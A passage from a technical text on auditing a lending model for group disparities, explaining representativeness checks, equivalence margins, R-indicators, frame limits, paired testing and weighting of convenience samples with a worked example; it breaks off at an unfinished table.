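2. Find reference figures for the target population, from the lender's own totals or from public statistics. Without them the check is impossible. As *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) puts it, nobody can demonstrate that a sample is representative of a population whose distribution is unknown. The definitions must match too. If an applicant starts online and finishes at a branch, both sources must count the application in the same way.
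3. Compare the sample with the reference figures separately for each group, one feature at a time and then in combination.
4. Measure the size of each difference, and estimate how far it could move the selection rates.
5. Look for empty cells, meaning combinations of features that occur in the target population but not in the sample. They show that overlap has failed.
6. Report the features that the auditor could not compare, such as income if the lender publishes no totals for it.

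Step 3 matters because a sample can match the population on every feature taken singly and still give the wrong disparity. Suppose the auditor had 4,000 records with the right group shares and the right overall online share of 47.5%, made up as follows:

| | Online | Branch | Selection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 1,100 | 1,900 | 63.7% |
| Group B | 800 | 200 | 60% |

The disparity would be only 3.7 points, further from the true value than the disparity in the original records. Group A now has too few online applications and group B too many, and the two errors cancel in the overall online share.

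Checking every combination of features soon becomes impractical. Five features with four categories each give 1,024 cells per group, more than the auditor's 1,000 records from group B. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard used only three features for their miniature, and that already made 54 cells. An auditor can reasonably check all pairs of features, and check larger combinations only for the few features that matter most.

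A cell can also be empty by chance. If the auditor drew 1,000 of group B's 5,000 applications at random, a cell that holds 5 of the 5,000 would be empty in about a third of samples, but one that holds 20 in only about 1%. An empty cell that should contain dozens of records probably means that something excluded them.

### Measuring each difference

For a feature with two categories, the standardised difference is

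d = (p_s − p_t) / √( [p_s(1 − p_s) + p_t(1 − p_t)] / 2 ),

where p_s is the share in the sample and p_t the share in the target population. For a numerical feature such as income, the auditor divides the difference in averages by the square root of the average of the two variances. Dividing by the spread puts all features on one scale. Medical researchers who compare treated and untreated patients often take a value above 0.1 as a sign of imbalance. For the lender:

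| | Records | Full year | Standardised difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group B's share | 25% | 25% | 0 |
| Online share, all applications | 80% | 47.5% | 0.72 |
| Online share, group A | 80% | 50% | 0.66 |
| Online share, group B | 80% | 40% | 0.89 |

A sample can have the same average income as the population and still differ in its shares of very poor and very rich applicants. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic compares whole distributions. For every income level, the auditor calculates the share of cases at or below it in the sample and in the population. The largest gap between the two shares is the statistic. The Wasserstein distance measures how far, on average, the auditor would have to move the sample's incomes to reproduce the population's. If the sample's distribution had the same shape as the population's but was 2,000 dollars higher throughout, the distance would be 2,000 dollars.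 A related measure, the maximum mean discrepancy, compares many features at once, although Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard warn that such comparisons take a lot of computing power on large datasets.

Coverage needs a different measure, such as entropy, −Σ s_i log s_i, where s_i is the share of the sample in category i. Entropy is highest when all categories are equally common. In group B's records, where 80% of applications are online, it is 0.50 using natural logarithms, and an even split would give 0.69. The population's entropy is 0.67, and a sample with higher entropy than that is more varied than the population but not a closer match to it.

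None of these measures takes account of how much the feature matters to the model. For a feature with two categories, the auditor can estimate the effect on a selection rate directly:

error in the rate = difference in online share × difference between the channels' approval rates.

For group B this is 40 points × (65% − 40%) = 10 points, and for group A it is 30 points × (70% − 60%) = 3 points. The 7-point difference is the whole error in the disparity. The calculation assumes that the records give the correct approval rate for each channel, as they do in this example. An auditor who finds such an error can try to correct it by weighting.

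### Why a significance test is not enough

Auditors often use a significance test to compare a sample with a population. The chi-square statistic adds up, over all categories,

(observed number − expected number)² / expected number.

If Group B's 1,000 records matched the population, 400 would be online applications and 600 would be branch applications, but 800 are online and 200 are branch. The chi-squared statistic is 400²/400 + 400²/600 = 667, far above the 5% cut-off of 3.84, so chance can't explain the difference. The result confirms that the selection was not random, which the auditor already knew.

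The result of such a test depends heavily on the number of records. Suppose the auditor had only 15 records from group B, 9 of them online. The online share would be 60% instead of 40%, enough to raise the expected selection rate by 5 percentage points. Yet the statistic would be 2.5, and the sample would pass. Now suppose an auditor of a national lender had a million records from group B, of which 40.1% were online. The statistic would be 4.17, so the sample would fail, even though the expected selection rate would rise by only about 0.03 points.

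A better approach is to set an equivalence margin, the largest difference the auditor will tolerate, before making the comparison. If the auditor accepts an error of 1 point in each group's selection rate, the online share may be off by 1 / 0.25 = 4 points in group B and by 1 / 0.10 = 10 points in group A. In the lender's records, the share is off by 40 and 30 points. The margin is tighter for group B because the channel affects its approval rate more. If several features are slightly off, their effects can add up, so each needs a smaller margin.

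When the reference figures are exact, the auditor can compare each difference with the margin directly. If they come from a survey, they have sampling error, so the whole confidence interval for the difference should lie within the margin. Suppose the auditor learned the online share from a random survey of 200 group B applicants. The usual 90% interval would extend almost 6 points either way, so the auditor couldn't confirm a match to within 4 points even if the two shares were identical.

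### Checking many features at once

When the data has dozens of features, an auditor can train a classifier to distinguish records in the sample from cases in the target population. The auditor labels each case by its source, trains the classifier on some cases and tests it on the rest. If there are equal numbers of cases from each source, accuracy near 50% means the classifier found no useful difference. In the lender example, a classifier that used only group membership would score 50%. Within group B, a classifier that used the channel would score 70% by labelling every online application "sample" and every branch application "population".

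A classifier trained to tell the sample from the target population can pick up combinations of features that the auditor didn't think to compare. But training it requires individual cases from the target population, and an auditor often has only totals. The classifier may also find differences that have nothing to do with the audited model's decisions, such as the format of a reference number. A poor classifier may miss real differences, so a score near 50% is only weak evidence of a match.

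Survey researchers summarise balance with the R-indicator. Schouten, Cobben and Bethlehem (2009), in *Indicators for the representativeness of survey response*, proposed it because the response rate alone is a poor guide to bias from non-response. The auditor estimates the probability that each kind of case enters the sample and calculates

R = 1 − 2S,

where S is the standard deviation of those probabilities across the population. If every case is equally likely to enter, S is zero and R is 1. According to Roberts et al. (2020), the more the probabilities vary, the more likely the respondents are to be unbalanced.

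The lender's records contain 32% of group A's online applications and 8% of its branch applications, compared with 40% and 6.7% for group B. These rates give S = 0.132 and R = 0.74. An auditor who used group as the only feature would get a perfect R of 1, because the records contain 20% of each group's applications. The indicator therefore means little without a list of the features used to calculate it.

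R also looks better when the sample is a small part of the population. If the auditor had 400 records with the same mix, every probability would be a tenth as large and R would be 0.97, although the measured disparity would still be 8 points. Dividing S by the average probability avoids this problem and gives 0.66 for both samples.

Researchers usually estimate response probabilities from data on individuals who didn't respond. *Estimation of response propensities and indicators of representative response using population-level information* (Bianchi, Shlomo and colleagues, 2019) presents a way to estimate them from population tables alone. This suits an auditor who has totals from the lender but no files on the missing applicants.

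### The Statistics Netherlands method

Statistics Netherlands, the Dutch statistical office, faced a similar problem when it audited a register of energy users for errors. Each of the register's 2,037,088 entries is assigned to one of 21 economic sectors, and the office wanted to know how often the sector was wrong. It already had 174,214 entries that staff had checked by hand or that had the same sector code in at least three sources. But these covered some sectors, such as health, much more thoroughly than others, such as construction and finance.

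Boeschoten, Scholtus and van Delden (2023), in *A note on efficient audit sample selection*, set a condition for a representative audit sample. Among entries with the same energy profile, such as small gas users, the chance of being in the sample must not depend on the recorded sector. They measure departures from this condition with the deviance,

D = 2 Σ n log(n / n̂).

The sum runs over every combination of sector, profile and audit status (in the sample or not). For each combination, n is the actual number of entries and n̂ is the number expected under the condition. To get n̂, the auditor multiplies the number of entries with that sector and profile by the share of the profile's entries that have that audit status. D is zero if the condition holds exactly. With I sectors and J profiles, the auditor can compare D with a chi-square cut-off for J(I − 1) degrees of freedom.

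For the lender, channel replaces sector and group replaces profile. The records contain 20% of group B's applications, so they should include 400 of its 2,000 online applications, but they include 800. Adding up all eight combinations gives D = 2,270, far above the cut-off of 5.99.

Boeschoten and colleagues also use the deviance to improve a sample. Within limits that the auditor sets, a computer searches for how many entries to add or remove in each combination to make the deviance as small as possible. The auditor then picks the entries at random. In the Dutch register, they added 1,200 entries and dropped 144,000, which left a final sample of 31,414. Its deviance was 117, below the cut-off of 147, though real estate and science were still under-represented. An attempt with 1,100 additions failed to meet the cut-off, but they note that the cut-off may be too strict for a large population,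 where tiny differences between the sample and the population produce a large deviance.

The lender example shows why discarding 144,000 checked entries can help. Suppose the auditor keeps all 800 branch records and removes online records at random until the branch and online shares match the year's.

| | Online records kept | Branch records | Selection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 600 | 600 | 65% |
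| Group B | 133 | 200 | 50% |

The sample shrinks from 4,000 records to 1,533, and the expected disparity returns to 15 points. The standard error rises from 1.8 points to about 3, which is worth accepting to remove an error of 7 points. To keep every online record, the auditor would need 2,800 more branch files, many of them on paper.

In simulations, Boeschoten and colleagues found that their method removed most of the bias. The usual formulas overstated the standard errors by 6% to 49%, so confidence intervals were wider than necessary. The method assumes that, among entries with the same recorded sector and profile, inclusion in the sample has no direct link to the true sector. Auditors who draw the sample themselves can ensure this, but those who receive a ready-made sample have to trust that it holds.

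### Features that nobody measured

The lender's auditor has to make the same kind of assumption, that approved and refused applications from the same group and channel were equally likely to enter the records. This has been true in the example so far. Now suppose it isn't, because branches that file electronically serve richer areas and approve 50% of group B's applications, while branches that file on paper approve 35%. Group B made 1,000 applications at electronic branches and 2,000 at paper branches, so its overall branch approval rate is still 40%. But the auditor's 200 branch records all come from electronic files, and half of them are approvals.

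After balancing the channels, the auditor would calculate group B's selection rate as 0.4 × 65% + 0.6 × 50% = 56%. The measured disparity would be 9 points instead of 15, and the impact ratio would be 0.86 instead of 0.77. The sample would match the population on every combination of group and channel, but the lender would wrongly pass the four-fifths rule. An auditor who compared branches would notice that those with paper files were missing, but only if the records named the branch.

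A failed check shows that a sample is unbalanced, but a passed check doesn't rule out differences in features the auditor didn't compare. For example, the Census Bureau's vaccination survey produced an estimate that was still far too high after adjustment for education and race. For the same reason, a sample chosen by the audited party may look representative and still mislead, so the auditor should control the selection.

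## What can be claimed about the sampled population alone

The lender's auditor cannot rule out hidden differences between the 4,000 records and the year's other 16,000 applications. Some conclusions hold anyway, because they concern only the cases the auditor examined or could have sampled.

### How far statistical theory reaches

Deming's case for limiting statistical conclusions to the frame starts from what he called the equal complete coverage. This is the result an auditor would get by examining every unit in the frame with the same staff, definitions, procedures and care as for the sample, at about the same time. It includes any mistakes those methods produce. If a clerk habitually puts some applicants in the wrong group, a complete coverage by that clerk would contain the same error. Deming defined a sample as a selected portion of the results of the equal complete coverage.

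Suppose the lender's frame is the electronic log of 13,500 applications and the auditor can learn every applicant's group. The model approved 7,050 of group A's 10,500 entries (67.1%) and 1,700 of group B's 3,000 (56.7%), so the disparity in the log is 10.5 percentage points. The disparity across all 20,000 applications is larger, at 15 points, because the log lacks most of the branch applications.

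Step by step, the argument runs:

1. A standard error describes only how much estimates vary between repeated draws from the frame.
2. A case outside the frame has no chance of selection, so it never affects any of those estimates.
3. Two target populations that are identical inside the frame but different outside it therefore produce the same possible samples with the same probabilities.
4. No calculation from a sample can tell the auditor which of the two populations is the real one, so a conclusion about cases outside the frame has to rest on knowledge of the subject.

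The log omits group B's 2,000 paper applications. Group B's selection rate for the year is 50% if the model approved 800 of them and 42% if it approved 400. The log is the same in both cases, so neither a sample from it nor the standard error can show which rate is correct. Someone who knows why some branches file on paper may have good grounds for preferring one figure.

Deming (1965), in *Principles of Professional Statistical Practice*, applied the same limit to the conditions of a study, such as its date and method. In his example, two medical treatments are compared among patients in Chicago. A pathologist might judge that the result holds for people with the same ailment anywhere in the world, but statistical theory provides no basis for that judgement. Deming also distinguished enumerative aims, which concern a definite lot of material, from analytic aims, which concern the causes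 that will produce more material in future. An audit of last year's decisions is enumerative, while predicting how the model will treat next year's applicants, whom no frame yet contains, is analytic.

Deming did not object to wider conclusions, and he thought clients could hardly avoid them. A company that surveys homemakers has to sell to those who were out when the interviewer called and to next year's homemakers. He wanted the client to draw such conclusions from knowledge of the subject, and the statistician to make clear where the statistical support ended.

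### A complete set of records

An auditor who counts every case in a defined set has no sampling error for that set. A second count of the lender's 4,000 records would give the same 8-point disparity. When an auditor draws n cases at random from N, the usual standard error is multiplied by √(1 − n/N), which is zero when n equals N. The predictions and group labels still have to be right, since errors in them don't shrink as n grows.

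Berk and Freedman (2001), in *Statistical Assumptions as Empirical Commitments*, give the example of a researcher who asks what share of the current residents of a shelter for abused women want restraining orders. The figure needs no margin of error if the staff use it to plan for those residents, but it does not support inferences about women in other shelters or about future residents.

Sociologists often have data on an entire population and calculate significance tests anyway. Berk, Western and Weiss (1995) call such a dataset an apparent population, meaning that nobody could collect more data, even in principle. Researchers disagree about whether a standard error means anything for such data.

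In *What's more general than a whole population?*, Neal Alexander (2015) argues that whether a confidence interval makes sense for data on a whole population depends on the question. In an election with full turnout, an interval around a candidate's share of the vote would be pointless, because the votes cast decide the result. If a national registry records every case of a cancer, an interval around the share of patients who are women can make sense, but only as a statement about a wider group, such as future patients. Using Bayesian methods or resampling the data doesn't remove the need to specify that group. Alexander reviewed 13 medical studies that had "whole population" in the title and reported intervals or significance tests in the abstract. Only two mentioned a wider population to which the results might apply.

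If a regulator had all 20,000 of the lender's applications, the 15-point disparity would be exact for that year. If the regulator treated the year as a random sample from a longer-running process, the usual formula would give a 95% interval of 13.4 to 16.6 points. But in the earlier example where the lender replaced its model on 1 July, the disparity was 10 points before the change and 20 points after. Both figures fall outside the interval because the formula assumes a single stable process and the lender had two.

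### A random draw from an accessible pool

If an auditor draws cases at random from a pool, the margin of error is valid for that pool. Suppose the auditor draws 1,000 entries from each group in the lender's log. A typical sample would show a disparity of 10.5 points, with a margin of 3.7 points either way after correcting for the size of the pool. The interval, 6.8 to 14.2 points, is a good estimate of the disparity in the log, but it excludes the 15-point disparity for the year.

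Recent methods for auditing with few queries also produce results about pools. In *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access*, the auditor sets a tolerated disparity, then queries cases at random from a held-out pool. After each answer, the auditor compares how well the results so far fit a disparity above the tolerance and one below it, and stops when one fits clearly better or the budget runs out. The researchers state that their verdicts concern the pool "rather than ... an unobserved population beyond it". Even for the pool, they do not claim that their stopping limits guarantee exact error rates.

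In *Audit Me If You Can*, Hartmann, Pohlmann and colleagues (2026) choose their queries deliberately. They compare how well a model ranks cases in different groups, measured for instance by the chance that it scores a random toxic comment above a random harmless one. Their method trains two stand-in models that roughly reproduce the model's answers so far, one with the largest disparity between groups that it can find and one with the smallest. It then queries the model on the cases where the stand-ins disagree most, which narrows the range between the two disparities.

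On a pool of about 50,000 comments from news sites, this method needed 144 queries to bring the average error below 0.02, while stratified random sampling needed 5,956. The audited model had a built-in disparity of about 0.14. On a similar number of biographies scored by GPT-4.1-mini, the method needed 340 queries instead of 1,748. But the disparities in that test were only 0.02 to 0.045, so an error of 0.02 could be as large as the disparity.

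The chosen cases are not a random sample, so the usual margin of error doesn't apply to them. The range between the stand-ins isn't a confidence interval, and it may not contain the pool's disparity if neither stand-in imitates the audited model well. Hartmann and colleagues could check their errors because they had a reference value for each pool.

### A single verified counterexample

A single counterexample refutes a claim that a model never does something. Suppose a lender states that its model never gives different decisions to two applications that differ only in the applicant's group. If an auditor finds one such pair with different decisions, the statement is false, regardless of how the auditor found the pair.

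The auditor has to verify that the two applications are identical in every other respect, and that the model version and cut-off are the ones the lender's statement covers. If the model's output is partly random, as it often is with language models, the auditor should also repeat both queries many times, because a difference between two answers may be due to chance.

A counterexample gives almost no information about frequency. Hartmann and colleagues make this point about red teaming, in which testers try to provoke failures. A tester who finds 30 failures may have found nearly all of them or a tiny fraction. The auditor can claim only a minimum rate. For example, 12 verified cases among the lender's 20,000 applications mean a rate of at least 0.06%.

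An audit that finds no failures can also put an upper limit on the failure rate in the pool it sampled, but only if the cases were drawn at random rather than hand-picked. Suppose 1,000 random draws from a large pool contain no failures. If the failure rate were 0.3%, this would happen only about 5% of the time (0.997^1,000 ≈ 0.05), so the auditor can say with 95% confidence that the rate in the pool is below about 0.3%.

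### Paired tests and random assignment

An auditor who can't choose cases at random may still be able to assign an attribute to them at random. Suppose the auditor writes 20 pairs of equally strong loan applications and sends them to the lender's branches, where staff have a say in the decision. For each pair, the auditor tosses a coin to decide which application gets a name common in group A and which gets one common in group B. The lender gives both applications the same answer in 11 pairs, approves only the one with the group A name in 8 pairs, and approves only the one with the group B name in 1 pair.

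To test whether the names mattered, the auditor first assumes that they made no difference to any decision. In each of the 9 split pairs, the lender would then have approved the same application whichever name it carried, and only the coin toss determined which name that was. Nine tosses have 2⁹ = 512 equally likely outcomes. The group A name lands on exactly eight of the approved applications in 9 of those outcomes, and on all nine in 1. A result at least this favourable to group A has a probability of 10/512, or 2.0%. Including equally lopsided results in favour of group B doubles the probability to 20/512, or 3.9%, which is below the usual 5% threshold. The estimated effect of the name is (8 − 1)/20 = 0.35, or 35 percentage points.

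The test is valid however the auditor chose the 20 pairs, because the probabilities come entirely from the coin. Senn (2022) describes the population in a randomised medical comparison as "all possible allocations to the patients studied". Here it is all the ways of allocating names to these 40 applications. The auditor also has to assume that the answer to one application doesn't depend on the name on another. The test doesn't show whether the effect would be 35 points among the lender's real applicants.

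If the auditor can query the model directly and it always gives the same output for the same input, the auditor does not need to assign names at random. The auditor can submit every application under both names and measure the exact effect of the name on those applications.

*Testing discrimination in practice*, a textbook chapter, reports that in the best-known correspondence study, CVs with white-sounding names were 50% more likely to get a callback than those with Black-sounding names. Because the names also suggested social class, critics asked whether employers were responding to class or to race. According to the chapter, such studies prove that discrimination exists, but the size of the effect may have no meaning outside the experiment.

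In-person tests have a further weakness because researchers can't randomly assign a tester's race. In a study of car dealerships that the chapter describes, 38 testers of similar age and education visited about 150 dealers in pairs, wearing similar clothes and following a script. Black men received final offers about $1,100 higher than white men did. To attribute that gap to race, the researchers had to assume they had matched the testers well.

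The US government's housing discrimination studies also used pairs of testers, who enquired about the same advertised home. The National Research Council's *Measuring Housing Discrimination in a National Study* (2002) describes a workshop on the study, which began in 2000. The study's sponsors said the target population was the housing market in the test cities. When workshop participants questioned this, the researchers replied that the actual population was the homes advertised in each city's main Sunday newspaper.

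That population excludes homes that owners let by word of mouth or advertise only in community papers, which some minority home-seekers may rely on more. The researchers used one newspaper per city, partly so that they knew each advertisement's chance of selection and partly so that they could compare their results with a similar 1989 study. They planned to add other sources later. The testers were also clearly qualified for the homes they asked about. Some participants thought this would understate discrimination, because agents might have more discretion over borderline applicants. A valid test of how agents treated these testers could therefore misjudge how much discrimination home-seekers face across a city.

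### What an interval from a convenience sample assumes

To interpret the interval of 4.5 to 11.5 points from the lender's 4,000 records, the auditor has to treat them as a random sample from some population. In the first of two ways Berk and Freedman describe to do this, the auditor names a real population, such as the year's 20,000 applications, and imagines a random draw from it. But the records' 80% online share is strong evidence that no such draw took place.

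Alternatively, the auditor can imagine the population too, defining it as all the records that the same processes might have produced. Berk and Freedman object that this is circular, because the population is defined only as the one from which the records are a random sample. They write that inferences to imaginary populations "are also imaginary". In *Sampling*, Freedman also warns that a convenience sample may not represent any definable population larger than itself.

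The formula also requires the cases to be independent. Berk and Freedman show the effect of dependence by simulating a probation officer who becomes stricter after citing someone for a violation. The chance of a citation is 50% if the officer cited the previous person and 10% otherwise. If 17 of 100 people receive citations, the usual formula gives a standard error of 3.8 points, but the correct one is 5.8. For a chain of decisions like this, the standard error grows by the factor √((1 + r)/(1 − r)), where r is the correlation between one decision and the next. Here r is 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4, so the factor is 1.53.

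An error of that size can change whether a result is statistically significant. In another of their examples, 34% of the people on probation in a district are Black, but Black people make up 45% of the 119 who receive citations. The gap is about 2.4 times the usual standard error, which is statistically significant. If dependence made the true standard error 1.5 times as large, the gap would be 1.6 standard errors and just miss the 5% threshold, even in a one-sided test.

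A model with fixed rules doesn't become stricter after a refusal, so this kind of dependence is less of a problem in an audit of its predictions. But the cases can still come in clusters. If the lender's 200 branch records from group B all came from four branches with similar customers, they would contain less information than 200 records from across the service area.

Some statisticians argue that a model of how the data arose can take the place of random selection. Sterba (2009) cites one psychology textbook that says no statistical logic justifies formal generalisation from non-random samples, and another that allows it under certain conditions. *Bayes, buttressed by design-based ideas, is the best overarching paradigm* rejects the common argument that every inference from a model must be wrong because all models are wrong.

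The reply is sound in principle. A model of this kind is a way of stating the subject knowledge that Deming asked for, and it lets other people see and dispute the assumptions. To justify the interval, though, the auditor has to show several things:

- which real population the records came from, and how they reached the auditor
- that approved and refused applications were equally likely to reach the auditor, at least among cases that are alike in the features the model includes
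- that the cases are independent, or that the calculation allows for the ways in which they aren't
- that the process stayed the same throughout the period, or that the model allows for the changes.

Sometimes an auditor can reasonably treat the available records as a random sample. Suppose the lender numbers its applications in order of arrival and stores them on ten disks according to the last digit. Two disks fail, and the auditor gets everything on the other eight. It would be reasonable to treat these records as a random sample of the year's applications, because the last digit has no plausible connection with the decision and the auditor can confirm that only two digits are missing. It would not be reasonable for the 4,000 records, which came from a log without most branch applications and from people who answered a letter.

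Berk and Freedman doubt that many convenience samples would pass such an examination. They recommend using the results to predict what a new study will find, and then doing that study. The lender's auditor could predict the approval rate at branches that still file on paper, then obtain some of those files. Using half of the existing records to predict the other half would be a much weaker test, because the auditor obtained both halves in the same way.

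### Whether narrow claims are useful to regulators

A regulator might object that an audit of 4,000 records is no help, because the regulator has to make decisions about all of the lender's applicants, including next year's. The lender could also answer any finding by saying that it applies only to the applicants in the sample.

This objection is strongest when the result is favourable. An impact ratio of 0.88 in these records is a poor reason to clear the model, since the missing applications may look quite different. An unfavourable result is more useful. A ratio of 0.60 would have described the treatment of 1,000 actual applications from group B, and the lender couldn't dismiss it as sampling error. It would give the regulator a good reason to demand the other 16,000 files. *Testing discrimination in practice* makes the related point that sufficiently blatant findings can justify intervention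 even when people interpret them differently.

The regulator will often have to act before it sees the other files, so it has to extend the result to the missing branches. Under Deming's division of responsibilities, the auditor would report what the records contain, and someone who knows the lending business would argue for the extension and take responsibility for it. The lender could then challenge either the arithmetic or the assumption about the missing branches. A single interval for "the model's disparity" would hide the difference between the arithmetic and the assumption.

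### The argument that science doesn't need representative samples

The epidemiologists Rothman, Gallacher and Hatch (2013) argue in *Why representativeness should be avoided* that a scientific study shouldn't aim for a representative sample. Immunologists, for example, deliberately use very unrepresentative hamsters. They say scientists reach general conclusions by controlling for other differences between the groups they compare, so that they can isolate a cause. If they are right, an auditor might ask why a carefully analysed set of 4,000 records shouldn't support a general conclusion about the lender's model.

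In a published reply, *On representativeness*, Elwood (2013) largely agreed with Rothman and colleagues that studies of causes don't need representative samples. Doctors apply the results of randomised trials to patients in other countries many years later, and the UK Biobank health study allows valid comparisons although only about 5.5% of the people it approached took part. But he added that "representativeness is critical" when a study measures how often something happens. Rothman and colleagues had already made an exception for opinion polls and public-health uses. Their rebuttal, *When it comes to scientific inference*, repeated that representative samples have a role in describing the health of specific populations.

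Ebrahim and Davey Smith (2013) warned that using volunteers can distort causal comparisons. In a large volunteer study by the American Cancer Society, heavy drinkers had a lower risk of stroke, although alcohol raises blood pressure, which increases the risk of stroke. Heavy drinkers who volunteer for a health study may be unusually healthy in other ways. An auditor who compares approval rates among people who volunteered their data could be misled in the same way.

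A measured disparity is a frequency, so the exception applies to it. Finding out how a model works is closer to the causal research that Rothman and colleagues had in mind. Suppose the lender's model deducts 10 points from every branch application's score and approves scores of 600 or more. An auditor with direct access to the model could discover this rule from a few dozen test cases chosen for convenience, and the rule would hold for every branch applicant as long as the lender kept that model.

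How much the rule adds to the disparity depends on who applies. The rule changes the decision only for branch applicants who would otherwise have scored 600 to 609. Suppose these are 12% of group B's branch applicants and 4% of group A's. Since 60% of group B and 50% of group A apply at branches, the rule adds 0.6 × 12 − 0.5 × 4 = 5.2 percentage points to the overall disparity. In a town where both groups had the same mix of scores and channels, the same rule would add nothing. Similarly, Nohr and Olsen (2013) argue that the importance of a cause of disease in a given population depends on the other causes present there, which change over time.

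A deliberately unbalanced sample can even be better for studying how a model works. Senn quotes Yates and Cochran's 1938 advice on farm trials, written when researchers could seldom choose sites at random. They thought that deliberately including sites with extreme conditions "may be of value", and that a lack of randomness did harm only if it left out certain types of site. An auditor could likewise include many applications with scores near the cut-off, where a small deduction changes the decision.

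### Three ways to word the lender's finding

The auditor might be tempted to write:

> The lender's model approves applicants from group A 8 percentage points more often than applicants from group B (95% interval: 4.5 to 11.5). Its impact ratio is 0.88, so it satisfies the four-fifths rule.

The arithmetic is correct, but the wording treats the records as a random sample of everyone the model assesses, and over the whole year the lender fails the rule. A version limited to the records would be:

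In the 4,000 application records the auditor received, the model approved 2,040 of 3,000 from group A (68%) and 600 of 1,000 from group B (60%). The difference is 8 percentage points and the impact ratio is 0.88. These figures cover every record received, so they have no sampling error, but they are not estimates for the lender's other 16,000 applications.

If the auditor has the lender's totals for each channel and knows why some files are on paper, a third version can go further:

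The disparity for the whole year was probably larger than the 8 percentage points found in the records. In the records, it was 5 points among online applications and 20 points among branch applications. Branches received 50% of group A's applications and 60% of group B's, but only 20% of each group's records came from branches. This conclusion assumes that the model treated the missing branch applications much like those in the records, which is plausible because the same model decided all of them and branches file on paper only when they lack a scanner. However, the auditor has not examined any paper files.

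The last version includes a checkable claim. If the auditor drew 200 of group B's 2,000 paper applications at random, the margin of error for their approval rate would be about 6 percentage points. That would usually be enough to distinguish the 40% approval rate in the branch records from 30%, but not from 35%.

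## How weighting carries a result to the target population

The lender's auditor could already say that the year's disparity was probably larger than the 8 points in the records. Weighting uses the same channel totals to estimate that disparity. It counts some records as more than one application and others as less than one, so that the weighted records have the same mix of channels as the year's applications.

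### The calculation

1. Choose the features to weight on. They should be related both to the prediction and to a case's chance of reaching the audit. For the lender, the channel is the only one.
2. Find the distribution of these features in the target population, separately for each group. According to the lender's totals, 50% of group A's applications and 40% of group B's were online.
3. Sort the sampled cases into cells, one for each combination of group and features. Every case in a cell gets the weight w = (the cell's share of its group in the target population) / (the cell's share of its group in the sample).
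4. Recompute the measure, counting each case w times. The selection rate becomes Σwy / Σw, where y is 1 for an approval and 0 for a refusal.

| | Share of the year's applications | Share of the records | Weight | Weighted approvals / weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, online | 50% | 80% | 0.625 | 1,050 / 1,500 |
| Group A, branch | 50% | 20% | 2.5 | 900 / 1,500 |
| Group B, online | 40% | 80% | 0.5 | 260 / 400 |
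| Group B, branch | 60% | 20% | 3 | 240 / 600 |

Group A's weighted rate is 1,950 / 3,000 = 65% and group B's is 500 / 1,000 = 50%. The disparity is 15 points and the impact ratio is 0.77, the same as for the full year. The match is exact only because the records in this example have the full-year approval rate in every cell.

The auditor has to calculate the shares within each group. Using the overall online share of 47.5% for both groups would give weighted rates of 64.75% and 51.9%, a disparity of 12.9 points.

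Survey statisticians call this kind of adjustment poststratification. Elliott and Valliant (2017), in *Inference for Nonprobability Samples*, point out that it requires only population totals, so the auditor doesn't need the missing files. If the adjustment uses several features, the lender may have totals for each one but not for their combinations. The auditor can then use raking, which adjusts the weights to match each feature's totals in turn and repeats until all the totals match.

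Weighting makes the estimate less precise, because a few heavily weighted records determine much of the result. A common approximation for the effective sample size is (Σw)² / Σw². For group B, this is 1,000² / (800 × 0.5² + 200 × 3²) = 500, half the number of records. For group A, the effective size falls from 3,000 to 1,920. These figures measure only the precision lost to unequal weights. The effective size of 25 calculated earlier for group B's unweighted records was lower because it also accounted for their bias.

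With the new sizes, the standard error of the disparity is √(0.65 × 0.35/1,920 + 0.50 × 0.50/500), or 2.5 points, and the 95% interval runs from about 10 to 20 points. The best estimate is that the lender fails the four-fifths rule, but the interval for the impact ratio runs from 0.70 to 0.84, so we can't rule out a pass from these records.

If the channel shares come from a survey, they add some uncertainty. With a random survey of 200 group B applicants, the margin of error for the disparity would grow from 4.9 points to 5.2. When the auditor has to estimate the weights, Elliott and Valliant recommend the bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples the data and recalculates both the weights and the result each time, so that the interval reflects both sources of error.

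### Two conditions

Steingrimsson, Gatsonis and Dahabreh (2021), in *Transporting a prediction model for use in a new target population*, worked out when weighting gives the right answer for a model's average error. They considered an analyst who has outcomes from one population and only the features of people in another. Adapted to an audit, their conditions are:

- Within each cell, sampled and unsampled cases behave alike. For a selection rate, this means that the model approves the same share of both.
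- Every cell that occurs in the target population has some chance of appearing in the sample. This is overlap.

In a simulation that met both conditions, a model's mean squared error was 45.8 in the target population. The unweighted estimate averaged 22.5, because people for whom the model predicted badly were less likely to be in the data. The weighted estimate averaged 45.8 over 10,000 runs. The researchers had built the simulation, so they knew which feature to weight on and how it affected inclusion.

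An auditor can partly check overlap by looking for empty cells. The first condition concerns cases the auditor hasn't seen, and Elliott and Valliant write that in most applications nobody can verify it.

### Why selection rates are easier than error rates

Suppose the auditor can submit any application to the lender's model and see the decision, as Singh and colleagues assume. If the auditor also knows the distribution of all the model's inputs within each group of the target population, they can calculate each group's selection rate by submitting every combination of inputs and averaging the decisions, weighting each by how common that combination is in the group. The first condition holds automatically because the model's prediction depends only on its inputs, so identical applications get the same decision whether or not they reached the audit.

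To weight the result to the target population, the auditor needs the joint distribution of the inputs. Separate totals for income and debt don't show how many applicants have both a low income and high debts. The model alone must also determine the decision. If branch staff can overrule it, identical applications may get different answers.

Outcomes, unlike the model's decisions, can differ between people with identical inputs. In the earlier example, 92% of group B's approved online applicants repay, compared with 77% of its approved branch applicants. Precision was 90% in the records, and weighting them by channel gives the correct full-year figure of 85%. Now suppose that people who agreed to release their files are more reliable than other people with identical applications, and that the repayment rates among all approved applicants are only 86% online and 71% at branches. The true precision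 is then 79%, but the weighted estimate is still 85%. Group B's weighted selection rate is still correct at 50%, because the model's decisions don't depend on whether an applicant would agree to release their file.

To estimate an error rate, the auditor therefore needs features that account for differences in repayment, including any that the model doesn't use. Steingrimsson and colleagues note that this may require many more features than are worth putting in a prediction model.

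### Modelling inclusion, the outcome or both

With two channels, the auditor can calculate the weights by hand, but with dozens of features most cells would be empty or nearly empty, so the auditor needs a statistical model. Elliott and Valliant describe two approaches.

The first is to model inclusion. The auditor treats the sample as if it came from a random draw with unknown probabilities, estimates those probabilities and weights each case by the inverse. For a volunteer web panel, the probability of inclusion is a product of the chances of having internet access, joining the panel, receiving the survey and answering it. The lender's records also passed through several steps:

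| Group B | In the electronic log | Applicant agreed | Group recorded | Chance of inclusion | Inverse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
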